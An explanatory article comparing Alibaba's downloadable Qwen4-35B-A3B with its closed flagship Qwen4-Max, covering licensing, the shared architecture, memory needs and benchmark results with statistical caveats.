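# Alibaba's open Qwen4-35B-A3B and closed Qwen4-Max

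## What Alibaba released and what it kept closed

Qwen4 is the newest generation of Qwen, a family of large language models from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can use this to answer questions, write software or work through a task with other programs. By 5 December 2026, Alibaba had released two Qwen4 models. Qwen4-Max, the largest and most capable of the generation, launched in November. It runs only on Alibaba's servers, and people can use it only through Alibaba's apps and its paid interface for developers. Qwen4-35B-A3B followed on 4 December. It is far smaller, and anyone may download it for free and run it on their own machine.

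The December release added the generation's first open model. It took nothing away from developers, because the flagship had been closed from its first day.

### Weights, access and model names

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. It chooses each new token by running a long calculation on the text so far, and training sets the numbers that determine the result, called parameters. Engineers tend to say "parameters" when they count these numbers and "weights" when they mean the learned values, which are stored in files. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The context window is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Both Qwen4 models accept about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words.

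The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the maker's apps or through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the maker's servers, usually for a fee per token. An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. A fully open-source model also comes with its training data and training code, so that others can study how it was made and build it again. Alibaba and most of the press use "open source" for downloadable weights alone. Qwen4-35B-A3B is an open-weight model, since Alibaba released neither the data nor the code. Faisal (2026) points this out in the body of *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B, the First Open Qwen 4 Model*, although the title uses the looser term.

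Both Qwen4 models are mixtures of experts (MoE). A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a mixture of experts divides much of the network into sub-networks, called "experts", and uses only a few of them for each token. Qwen4-35B-A3B chooses eight experts out of 256 and adds one that it always uses, according to oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post that introduced the model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. This design reduces computation but does little to reduce storage, because the machine must keep the unused experts available for later tokens.

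The name "35B-A3B" means that the model has about 35 billion parameters in total, of which about 3 billion are active, or used for any one token. A Qwen name with a single figure, such as Qwen3.8-27B, usually marks a dense model. The figures are rounded, and published counts differ. oaoage gives 3.8 billion active parameters, and Qwen's Hugging Face page lists 57 billion parameters in total. According to TrustList's software directory entry, *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, the larger total includes the 35 billion plus about 20 billion for n-gram embeddings (a lookup table for short runs of tokens) and 2 billion for a component that predicts several tokens ahead.

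Qwen4-Max's name doesn't include its size, but Deutscher (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with training, attention optimizations*, reports that its main network has 2.4 trillion parameters, with 71 billion active. That is nearly 70 times as many total parameters as the open model has. At two bytes per parameter, a common way to store weights, the open model takes up about 70 gigabytes and Qwen4-Max's main network about 4.8 terabytes.

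Most comparisons set the new pair against three older models, all from August 2026:

- Qwen3.8-Max was the previous flagship. It also had 2.4 trillion parameters, with 95 billion active, as reported in eWeek's *Alibaba Launches 2.4 Trillion-Parameter Qwen3.8-Max for Autonomous AI Tasks*.
- Qwen3.8-27B came out alongside it as the small model for ordinary hardware; Alibaba says that a compressed version runs even on a laptop, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*.
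- Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight model with 125 billion parameters and 6 billion active. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes a description of it as an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture.

### From the November preview to the December download

Alibaba first let people try Qwen4-Max on Wednesday 11 November. Developers could subscribe to the Token Plan, and everyone else could use Alibaba's products, including the Qwen app and the coding tool Qoder, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026). The Chinese news report *阿里宣布Qwen4即将发布 Qwen4-Max预览版已接入千问办公等产品* (凤凰网, 2026) noted that Alibaba had not yet said whether Qwen4 would be open, or given a parameter count or API price. The report also explains that a preview on Alibaba's platform is a version for testing new abilities and collecting feedback. Alibaba may keep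 changing it, while the later commercial version is meant to be stable enough for production work.

Qwen4-Max became generally available on Monday 16 November. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) names QwenCloud, Alibaba's cloud service for its models, as the main channel, alongside Qwen Studio, QwenWork and Qoder. Alibaba gave away one piece of software that day, the Qwen-Live-Delivery-Plugin. According to Deutscher, this extension lets Qwen4-Max deliver a first draft early and improve it while the user comments. The plugin doesn't include the model, so anyone who installs it still has to send requests to Alibaba.

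The launch post discussed open models only in its last paragraph. According to Park (2026), in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델*, a detailed Korean reading of the post, Alibaba wrote there that Max was only the first look at Qwen4 and that smaller models of the same lineage, trained with the same generation of techniques, would follow as open source. Alibaba gave no sizes or dates. Park found no Qwen4 weights on Qwen's Hugging Face account on 17 November.

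With so little to go on, news reports gave different timings for the smaller models. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) says they will arrive "soon", while Deutscher says "further down the line". 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4* reports that Alibaba would open the small and mid-size models one after another. AlternativeTo's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max, its most advanced AI model* (2026) places them ahead of Qwen 5, a planned generation of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. EconoTimes also mentions an earlier Alibaba roadmap that named Flash and Plus models and a 27-billion-parameter model for local use. The first model Alibaba opened differs in size and design from that 27B model.

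Alibaba did not mention Qwen4-Max's weights in its launch post, so it neither promised a later release nor ruled one out. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, fairly reports that the company "is keeping its weights closed". When Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max in August, three months earlier, it announced at once that the weights would follow the next week, and it released them on time. If it had intended the same for Qwen4-Max, it would probably have said so. Stan also contrasts Qwen4-Max with earlier Qwen flagships in general, which is too broad. Only one earlier Max model was open, since Qwen3.8-Max was the first with downloadable weights, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

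On 4 December, 18 days after the general release of Max, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on Hugging Face and on ModelScope, its own model-sharing site. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) describes it as the first of the small and mid-size Qwen4 models, which is consistent with the November promise. 第一财经's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports that developers, research institutions and companies worldwide could download the model, deploy it and use it commercially for free. Neither report includes a statement from Alibaba about the weights of Max.

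According to Faisal, the Qwen team says more open Qwen4 models are coming, but again gives no dates. Alibaba also plans to offer the small model through its own API, but has not yet published a price. Customers who don't want to run the open model themselves will then be able to pay Alibaba for access, as they do with Max, but they will also be able to leave and run the same model elsewhere.

### The Apache 2.0 licence

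Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that the Apache Software Foundation published in 2004. Under this licence, users may download the model, modify it and use it commercially, as TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) summarises. They may also pass it on to others. There is no fee, no limit on the number of customers and no list of forbidden uses.

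The conditions apply mainly to people who redistribute the model. They must include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they changed. They don't have to publish their changes and may offer their own version under different terms, so a company can build a product on the model and keep its improvements private. The licence also grants rights to any contributors' patents that the work would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses those rights. It doesn't allow use of the Qwen trademark except to say where the work came from, and the model comes without a warranty.

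The copyright permission under Apache 2.0 is irrevocable, so anyone who already had a copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B and kept to the conditions could go on using it even if Alibaba removed the download page or put its next model under stricter terms. Alibaba does not use Apache 2.0 for every model it opens. In August it released Qwen3.8-27B under this licence and Qwen3.8-Max under a more restrictive one, as eWeek reported. The term "open-weight" means that a model's weights are available, but developers need the licence to know how they may use them.

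### What a developer can do with each model

| | Qwen4-35B-A3B, with downloaded weights | Qwen4-Max, through Alibaba's apps and API |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect it | Yes, down to single weights, but without the training data or training code | No; only its output and what Alibaba publishes about it |
| Fine-tune it | Yes, on the developer's own data | Only if Alibaba offers this as a service |
| Run it offline | Yes, on a machine with enough memory | No; the model runs on Alibaba's servers |
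| Keep an old version | Yes; a saved copy stays as it is | No; Alibaba decides how long a version remains available |
| Resell it | Yes, changed or unchanged, under the licence conditions | Not the model itself; Alibaba's terms govern products that use the API |

Inspection matters most to researchers, who can run the weights on their own computers and record what happens inside the network while it produces an answer, or change part of it and see what stops working. An API gives them the answer and little else. But they can't learn from the weights which texts Alibaba trained the model on, and without the data it is hard to settle some questions, such as whether the training set included a benchmark's answers.

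Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a firm's support letters or code. Since this changes the weights, it requires either a copy of them or the cooperation of someone who has one. On Qwen's page, Hugging Face provides ready-made instructions for fine-tuning the model and for making a 4-bit version of it. Making a 4-bit version is an example of quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits into less memory, usually with some loss of accuracy.

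Who can run the open model at home depends largely on quantization. Alibaba says a quantized version works on a single consumer graphics card, according to 凤凰网. Faisal cites a 3-bit version that needs a machine with 18 gigabytes of memory. It comes from Unsloth, which develops tools for compressing and fine-tuning models. Once users have downloaded the files, they don't have to send requests to an outside server. For a hospital or law firm with confidential records, that may matter more than a higher benchmark score.

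Anyone who downloads the open weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B can keep that version. A company that has tested its product with them can go on using the same weights for years, and a scientist can use them to repeat an experiment. Users of the Qwen4-Max preview had no such assurance, since Alibaba could update the model at any time. The commercial version should be more stable, but it will be available only as long as Alibaba chooses to run it.

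For many customers the closed flagship is still the more practical model, because they can use it without buying hardware. Even if Alibaba published the 4.8 terabytes of weights, a developer with one graphics card could do little with them. Keeping Qwen4-Max closed most hurts cloud providers and large companies with their own data centres, which could have run it themselves or sold access to it in competition with Alibaba.

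## Technical documents on how the two models are built

Alibaba published the Qwen4 design before it released any model under that name. The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) gave the formulas behind the preview model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the experiments that led to them when Alibaba openly released the model in August 2026. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) explains the same model from the perspective of engineers who run it. The small Qwen4 model has a model card, the specification sheet that comes with the weights, and Park's *Qwen4-35B-A3B 공개* (2026) sets out its figures. Park also describes Qwen4-Max as a flagship with the same structure.

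Qwen4-35B-A3B turns each token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, which then passes through 40 layers. Each layer first brings in information from earlier tokens and then sends the result through its experts, which work on one token at a time. The layers come in ten groups of four, in which three layers use Gated DeltaNet to bring in the earlier information and the fourth uses Qwen Sparse Attention.

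Both methods avoid the computation and memory that ordinary attention requires. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all the earlier tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to the best matches. This is precise, but the layer has to store every key and value (the KV cache), and the computation needed to read a text grows with the square of its length.

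### Gated DeltaNet: a memory of fixed size

A Gated DeltaNet layer keeps no list of past tokens. Instead it has a grid of numbers, the state, which it updates at each token. If $S$ is the state and $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value, the update is

$$e_t = v_t - (\alpha_t S_{t-1})^{\top} k_t$$

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + \beta_t\, k_t e_t^{\top}$$

$$y_t = S_t^{\top} q_t$$

The layer first multiplies the old state by $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, so that the state fades. It then looks up the value stored in the faded state under the new key, and $e_t$ is the difference between that value and the new one. The layer writes $e_t$ into the state with strength $\beta_t$, also between 0 and 1, and uses the query to read out $y_t$. The network computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token, so it can learn which text to forget and which to keep.

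Suppose the state returns 5 for a key and the new value is 7. Without fading and at full write strength, the update adds the difference of 2, so the state then returns 7 for that key. A memory that only added new values to old ones would return 12. Because of this correction, values don't pile up in the state when a key repeats.

Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* lists the head sizes of the earlier Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. (A head is one of several such calculations that a layer runs in parallel.) If the new model keeps those sizes, each Gated DeltaNet layer would hold 32 grids of 128 by 128 numbers, or one mebibyte at 16 bits per number, however long the text. An attention layer of the earlier model stores two kibibytes per token, so beyond 512 tokens it needs more memory than the grids. At the full context of 1,048,576 tokens, ten attention layers would need about 21 gigabytes of cache, and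 forty would need about 86.

A fixed-size state can't preserve every detail of a long text, so the design keeps some attention. To test the mixture, the Qwen team trained three models on the same amount of text, each with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. The model with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9 on nine benchmarks. The second, which used full attention in every fourth layer and limited attention in the others to the last 128 tokens, averaged 51.2. The model that mixed Gated DeltaNet with attention averaged 53.8. At this scale, the mixture scored highest and needed less computation than full attention in every layer, but the models were small and were trained on far less text than a finished product.

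### Qwen Sparse Attention: choosing which tokens to read

Every fourth layer can go back to individual tokens anywhere in the text. It saves work by choosing a few of them first. A small component called the indexer divides the text into blocks of four tokens and averages the four keys in each block. For the token at position $t$, it gives block $b$ the score

$$s_{t,b} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{128}} \sum_{h=1}^{4} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\langle q_{t,h}, \bar{k}_b\rangle\right)$$

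where $\bar{k}_b$ is the block's averaged key, $q_{t,h}$ is one of four small queries, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer keeps the 512 blocks with the highest scores and performs ordinary attention on the tokens in them. It uses their original keys and values, so the averaging affects only the choice.

The same limit applies to the small Qwen4 model, according to Park's summary of Hugging Face's launch post, merve and Yakefu's *Welcome Qwen 4* (2026). Each sparse attention layer reads at most 2,048 tokens (4 × 512), plus up to three from the last unfinished block. At the end of a text that fills the context window, that is at most 2,051 of 1,048,576 tokens, or about 0.2%. The model has ten such layers, and each selects tokens separately. Even if their selections never overlapped, together they would read just under 2% of the text directly. Information from the rest can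 reach the new token only through the Gated DeltaNet states or through tokens that incorporated it earlier.

For the preview model at a million tokens, the Qwen team measured attention that was 7.6 times faster while reading the prompt and 4.9 times faster while writing. The speedup is far below 500 times because the indexer still has to score every block, and a million tokens make 262,144 blocks. LMSYS point out that beyond a few thousand tokens, the indexer accounts for more of the layer's computation than the attention itself. The method doesn't save storage, because the layer has to keep all the keys and values in case a block that scores low now scores high for a later token. The smaller cache comes from having only one attention layer in four.

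Skipping so much text did little harm in Alibaba's own tests. The preview model averaged 75.9 on eight general benchmarks with full attention and 76.8 with sparse attention. The long-text results are more useful for judging the million-token window. In one test, the model has to find a particular item among eight similar ones in a long conversation. With sparse attention, it scored 93.0 at 256,000 tokens, 40.5 at 512,000 and 26.4 at a million. Full attention did worse at the two longer lengths. A model of this design can accept a million tokens, but the preview model was already unreliable at this kind of search at 512,000.

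### The gated residual: four paths between layers

In most language models, each layer adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the next layer reads from that total. Something an early layer wrote then has to compete with everything added since. Qwen4 keeps four running totals, called branches. Before each step, the model scales the numbers in every branch to a standard size, giving $\hat{R}_i$, and combines them:

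$$x = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} G_i \odot \hat{R}_i$$

Here $G_i$ is a list of gates between 0 and 1, one for each number in the branch, and $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists number by number. The step takes $x$, produces an output $y$, and adds it to each branch with a weight $s_i$ between 0 and 2:

$$R_i' = R_i + s_i\,y$$

The network computes both the gates and the weights from the current contents of all four branches. To limit the computation the gates require, it passes those contents through a bottleneck one eighth of the vector's length. For the small model that should be 256 numbers, which matches the model card.

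The gated residual has four branches, so it has to move more data than an ordinary network with one. It saves work only compared with earlier multi-branch designs, which also mixed the branches with one another at each step. The Qwen team found that the mixing added little and dropped it. In their comparison of models with 25 billion parameters, the average score was 50.9 with a single stream, 54.5 with a rival four-branch design and 54.7 with the gated residual. The last two scores are practically equal. Stability is a better argument for the gated version. At four times the best learning rate, training error jumped frequently with the older Qwen structure but not with the new recipe.

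### N-gram embeddings: a table for short phrases

An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Some knowledge is tied to short n-grams, such as names and set phrases, and a model can look it up instead of computing it. *Qwen4's 35B is really about 55B* (Kellogg, 2026) uses the phrase "New York City" as an example. At "City", the last two tokens are "York City" and the last three are "New York City". The model applies eight hash functions to each of these n-grams to get eight row numbers in a large table. It then fetches the 16 rows, each with 128 numbers, and joins them into one vector of 2,048 numbers.

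The table has about 20.5 billion parameters in roughly 160 million rows, far fewer than the number of possible token pairs, so many phrases must share a row. Two phrases are much less likely to share all eight of their rows, which is a good reason to use several hash functions. Training sets the contents of the rows, and the hash functions stay fixed.

The model uses the lookup once, at its second layer. Each of the four residual branches has a gate that sets how much of the vector to add, based on what the branch already contains. The gate can therefore weaken a lookup that doesn't fit the context.

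The table adds many parameters but almost no computation. It can also be stored outside the graphics card's expensive memory, because the tokens alone determine which rows are needed, and the program can fetch them while the first layer is running. When LMSYS moved the preview model's table to ordinary memory on a server with four graphics cards, this freed about 25 gigabytes on each card and hardly changed the speed.

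The best evidence on what such a table stores comes from another Chinese lab, DeepSeek, which had tried the same idea under the name Engram. DeepSeek switched off the lookup in a trained model and reran the benchmarks. By Kellogg's calculation, the model lost 56 to 71% of its score on factual recall but only 7 to 19% on reading comprehension. It also lost a third or more on mathematical and other step-by-step problems, so the table does more than store facts. Qwen's table may work differently, and a model trained without a table would have learned some of this in its other parameters. In the Qwen team's experiments, adding rows to the table kept improving text prediction, but benchmark scores eventually stopped rising.

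### Multi-token prediction: drafts that the main model checks

A language model normally runs all its layers once for each new token. Qwen4-35B-A3B has an extra module of about 2 billion parameters that predicts several tokens ahead. The main model then checks these predictions together in a single run and keeps those before the first one it rejects. The module can save time without lowering the quality of the text, because the main model still determines which tokens are kept.

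With four guesses per run, the preview model produced an average of 4.07 tokens out of a possible five across five benchmarks. The benchmarks were mostly mathematics and programming tasks, where the next few tokens are often easy to guess. The module reuses the blocks chosen at the start of each round, because choosing new ones for every guess would be slow in a long text. Reusing blocks made no real difference to the number of accepted guesses.

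### Parameter counts and the two figures for active parameters

The two Qwen4 models and the preview model have these sizes:

| | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network | 35 billion | 125 billion | 2.4 trillion |
| Active for each token | 3 billion | 6 billion | 71 billion |
| Active share of main network | 8.6% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| N-gram embeddings | about 20 billion | 51 billion | 328 billion |

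Max's main network is almost 70 times as large as the small model's, but it uses only about 24 times as many parameters for each token. Max's n-gram table is just 16 times as large. The small model therefore depends more on its table, which contains over a third of its parameters, compared with about 12% in Max.

The small model's card gives 3 billion active parameters, and Hugging Face gives about 3.8 billion. The published dimensions suggest that both are right and that they count different things. The following estimate assumes that the model keeps the vocabulary and head sizes of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B:

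| Part of the small model | Parameters used for each token |
|---|---|
| Nine experts in each of 40 layers | 1.13 billion |
| 30 Gated DeltaNet layers | 1.01 billion |
| Gated residual | 0.34 billion |
| Ten sparse attention layers | 0.29 billion |
| Routers, which choose the experts | 0.02 billion |
| **Subtotal** | **2.79 billion** |
| Output vocabulary | 0.51 billion |
| Input vocabulary | 0.51 billion |
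| **Total** | **3.81 billion** |

The vocabulary parts are two tables, each with a row for each of about 248,000 tokens. The active parameter count is 2.8 billion without these tables, which rounds to 3 billion, and 3.8 billion with both. The best count for estimating the model's speed is about 3.3 billion, which includes only the output table, because the model uses that whole table to choose a token but reads just one row of the input table. The same method gives 35.0 billion parameters for the whole main network when it includes all 256 routed experts and the shared one, so the assumed sizes are probably close.

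### How much memory the weights need

Multiplying the parameter counts by the number of bits and dividing by eight gives these sizes in gigabytes:

| | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main network, 35 billion | 70 | 17.5 | 13.1 |
| N-gram table, 20.5 billion | 41 | 10.3 | 7.7 |
| Multi-token prediction, 2 billion | 4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | **115** | **28.8** | **21.6** |

Park reports that the 16-bit files for Qwen4-35B-A3B take up 106 gibibytes, or about 114 gigabytes. At 16 bits, 35 billion parameters would take up 70 gigabytes.

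Quantized files are larger than the simple calculation suggests. Unsloth's guide to running Qwen4-35B-A3B gives 17.2 to 19.4 gigabytes for its 3-bit versions without the n-gram table, where the calculation gives 13.9. That is about 3.7 to 4.2 bits per parameter, so "3-bit" is a rough size class. Quantization programs usually keep the most sensitive parts of a network at higher precision, and they must also store scaling factors for converting the short numbers back.

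These files explain the reported minimum of 18 gigabytes of memory plus 20 gigabytes of disk. The memory holds the main network at 3 bits per parameter, and the disk holds the n-gram table, which takes up 20.5 gigabytes at 8 bits. InsiderLLM's *Qwen 4 35B-A3B Is Here* (2026) describes a 4-bit download in which the table takes up only 11.5 of 35 gigabytes. Users also need disk space for the main file, which the computer copies into memory at the start, so 40 gigabytes of disk is a safer allowance than 20.

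The table can stay on a disk because the model reads only sixteen rows of it per token. At 16 bits per value, those rows come to four kibibytes. At 100 tokens a second, that is about 0.4 megabytes a second, which any solid-state drive can deliver. The model also reads 3.3 billion active parameters from the main network for every token, which come to 1.2 gigabytes even at exactly 3 bits each. At the same speed, that is more than 120 gigabytes a second, which is too fast for a drive but not for a graphics card reading its own memory.

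The 18 gigabytes leave hardly any room for the text itself. Unsloth recommends its smallest 3-bit versions for a machine of this size, and only with a short context. By the estimate above, the cache takes about two gigabytes for 100,000 tokens and 21 for a million, unless the user compresses it as well. A full context would need more memory than the 3-bit model, so people who run the model on a laptop can't use the million-token window in practice.

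Even at 3 bits, Max's main network would take up 900 gigabytes, and its n-gram table another 123.

### What the small model discloses about Max

The model card for Qwen4-35B-A3B confirms every part of the August design: the three-to-one pattern of Gated DeltaNet and sparse attention, the four residual branches, the n-gram table, the multi-token module and the mixture of experts. For Max, the published sizes directly confirm two of these parts. Max has far fewer active parameters than total parameters, so it must be a mixture of experts, and it has its own n-gram embeddings. The evidence for the other parts is that Max is described as having the same structure. There is little reason to doubt this description, but nobody outside Alibaba can check it against the model files.

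Models with the same structure can still differ in many of their dimensions. The preview model has 48 layers, vectors of 2,560 numbers and 512 experts, of which ten run for each token. The small Qwen4 model has 40 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and 256 experts, of which eight run for each token along with the shared expert. Since Alibaba changed all of these between two models of one design, we can't infer from either model what it chose for Max.

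The small model's 35 billion weights can't be converted into Max's 2.4 trillion either, because training produces each set separately. The weights also don't show what texts Alibaba used for training, or how it trained the finished network to follow instructions and use tools. Nor do they show whether Alibaba trained the small model on answers from Max, which is a common way to improve a small model.

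Competitors can learn more about the training from the August paper than from the December download. The paper names Muon as the main optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training. It also describes how the team added sparse attention late in the process. The team first trained only the indexer to imitate full attention, for 1,000 steps, and then trained the whole network for 8,000 steps on about 200 billion tokens. The paper also reports tests of sparse attention on a model of the 35B-A3B size. It was public three months before Max launched and concerns the preview model, so Alibaba may have trained Max differently.

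The December weights are more useful for studying how the design behaves. In a model with the gated residual, the Qwen team found that one branch carried the output of early attention layers across much of the network, while the other three served nearby layers. Outside researchers can now look for the same pattern in Qwen4-35B-A3B, switch off a branch or the n-gram table, and measure what the model loses. They can't check whether Max has the same pattern.

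## Benchmark results from Alibaba and from outside testers

The published tests support Alibaba's claim that Qwen4-35B-A3B is strong for its size. The model scores clearly below Qwen4-Max, though few results compare the two directly. Alibaba produced most of the scores. The main outside results come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests language models and combines each model's scores into its Intelligence Index.

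### What the tests ask a model to do

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In the simplest kind, the model answers each question once. In an agentic benchmark, the model uses tools to work through a task over many steps. A program called a harness runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results, until the model finishes or reaches a limit.

The NL2Repo score depends on the harness as well as the model. Alibaba tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in April 2026 with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code and allowed up to 900 turns, according to Alibaba Cloud. With a limit of 100 turns, the same model might have scored much lower.

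Six agentic tests matter most for the Qwen4 models:

- DeepSWE v1.1 tests software engineering. The model has to find its way around a code project and change it as requested, and automated tests check whether the program then behaves correctly.
- NL2Repo starts with a written specification and an empty folder. The model has to produce a complete software library, and the score is the average share of the library's tests that pass. Alibaba Cloud classes it as a test of long programming tasks.
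- Terminal-Bench gives the model a command line on an isolated computer and a job to do there, such as repairing a program or setting up a server. A script then checks the state of the machine, and the score is the share of jobs done correctly.
- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 is another software engineering test, and a much harder one for Alibaba's smaller models.
- APEX Agents v1.1 consists of office work from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The model works with a project's files, and graders check the result against a list of criteria.
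- AutomationBench-AA tests whether a model can automate business tasks that involve several applications, such as copying a customer's details from one system to another.

The benchmarks don't all score partial work the same way. NL2Repo gives partial credit, so a model scores 50 if each library it writes passes half of its tests, even though none of the libraries fully works. Terminal-Bench gives credit only for finished jobs, so a model that half finishes every job scores zero.

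The "AA" in two of the names probably stands for Artificial Analysis. If so, Alibaba reports results on an outside firm's versions of these tests, which makes the choice of tasks more neutral, though the results aren't independent if Alibaba ran the tests.

### Alibaba's 12 tests of Qwen4-35B-A3B

Alibaba compared Qwen4-35B-A3B with three other models on 12 tests. Two of these models, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, are Alibaba's own from August. The third is Inkling 2 Mini, a model of similar size that Thinking Machines Lab released on 21 November. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, co-founded the US company.

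The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 compares Qwen4-35B-A3B with other models on 12 tests in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Inkling 2 Mini on 11 tests and tied on the other. It beat Qwen3.8-27B on ten, including Terminal-Bench 4.1, and the much larger Flash-Next on six.

These are the known results against Flash-Next:

| Test | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (medical questions) | 47.4 | 34.8 |
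| DeepSWE v1.1 | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| NL2Repo | 51.7 | lower |
| AutomationBench-AA | higher | lower |
| VideoIndex (understanding video) | higher | lower |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | 16.1 | 27.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 21.2 | higher |
| APEX Agents v1.1 | lower | higher |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | lower | higher |

On the two software engineering tests, the small model leads Flash-Next by 3.1 points on DeepSWE but trails it by 11 on FrontierCode. That makes it doubtful that the small model can replace Flash-Next for programming, at least for difficult work. Its largest lead in the table is on HealthBench Professional, so its advantage isn't confined to code.

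How much a difference means depends partly on the number of tasks. If a score is the share of $n$ tasks solved, and two models solve shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Statisticians usually want a difference of at least two standard errors before they rule out luck in the choice of tasks. That would take about 2,000 tasks for the DeepSWE result and about 110 for the FrontierCode result. The formula overstates both numbers somewhat because it treats the two models' results as independent, when models tend to fail on the same hard tasks. But agentic coding benchmarks rarely have close to 2,000 tasks, because each task takes so long to build and run. The two models are best regarded as roughly level on DeepSWE, while the loss on FrontierCode is probably real.

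The new model's ten wins in 12 tests against Qwen3.8-27B are more convincing than any single result. If the two models were equally good, the new one would win ten or more of 12 independent tests only about 2% of the time. Alibaba's tests aren't independent, since several measure similar skills, and Alibaba chose which ones to publish. Even so, the new model won on tests as different as medical questions and terminal work.

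Several publications report these scores, but probably all from the same runs. 凤凰网 attributes the 12-test comparison to official data. Unsloth gives the same DeepSWE score as Alibaba, 61.8, and adds the 21.2 for Terminal-Bench without saying who measured it. A German report, Schock's *Qwen4-35B-A3B: Alibabas offenes Modell für Agenten* (2026), seems to credit Artificial Analysis with the comparison, but the tests and winners it lists match the official table, so Alibaba is the likelier source. Schock also notes that the model card shows the scores only in a chart, and found no independent user runs on release day.

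### Alibaba's tests of Qwen4-Max

Alibaba compared Qwen4-Max with stronger models than it used for Qwen4-35B-A3B, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Max led on four of the 16 tests, so the individual results are important context for Alibaba's statement that the model came near the top in coding, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

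Two of them, both of which Stan quotes, show how much the ranking depends on the test:

| Test | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 75.7 | 74.2 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

Max leads Opus by 1.5 points on DeepSWE. By the formula above, it would take more than 6,000 tasks to tell such a difference from luck, so the two models are level on this test. On Terminal-Bench, Max is 11.1 points behind Opus and 18.7 behind Kimi. These gaps are large, and Alibaba, which published the figures, had little reason to exaggerate how far its own model trails.

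Alibaba also reported that the average cost of a task on Work360, a test it developed for internal use, fell 62%, from $4.43 with Qwen3.8-Max to $1.67 with Qwen4-Max. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, the older model generated more tokens than its rivals and cost $1.13 per task on the Intelligence Index in August, about twice as much as Qwen3.7-Max.

Alibaba says Qwen4-Max does more work with fewer tokens. The saving in dollars doesn't show how many fewer, because a task's cost also depends on the price per token, and Alibaba lowered its API prices at the same launch. If the average price had halved, for example, a 25% cut in tokens would have been enough to produce the whole saving. Customers care about the cost of a task, but the token count would be a better measure of the model's efficiency. An outside tester would have to measure it on public tasks, because Work360 is Alibaba's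 own.

### The Intelligence Index and the cost per task

Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index in October, and its scores aren't comparable with those from the version used in August, which combined nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. Qwen4-Max's score of 43 in November therefore doesn't mean that it is worse than Qwen3.8-Max, which scored 58 in August.

智东西 gives these results for Qwen4-35B-A3B and models near it:

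| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 25 |
| Ling-3.2-air, 124 billion parameters | 23 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | 20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 20 |

This is the best outside evidence for the small model. Artificial Analysis and Alibaba agree that it is better than Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini, and the five-point lead is large compared with the other differences in the table. The result for Ling-3.2-air also supports Alibaba's claim that the new model can compete with some models with more than 100 billion parameters.

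According to 智东西, Qwen4-35B-A3B has the highest index score of any model with fewer than 150 billion total parameters, and of any with fewer than 5 billion active parameters. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has too many active parameters for the second group, and it is also too large for the first if its n-gram table counts toward the total. So neither these rankings nor Alibaba's own tests, in which Qwen4-35B-A3B won six of 12, show which of the two models is better overall.

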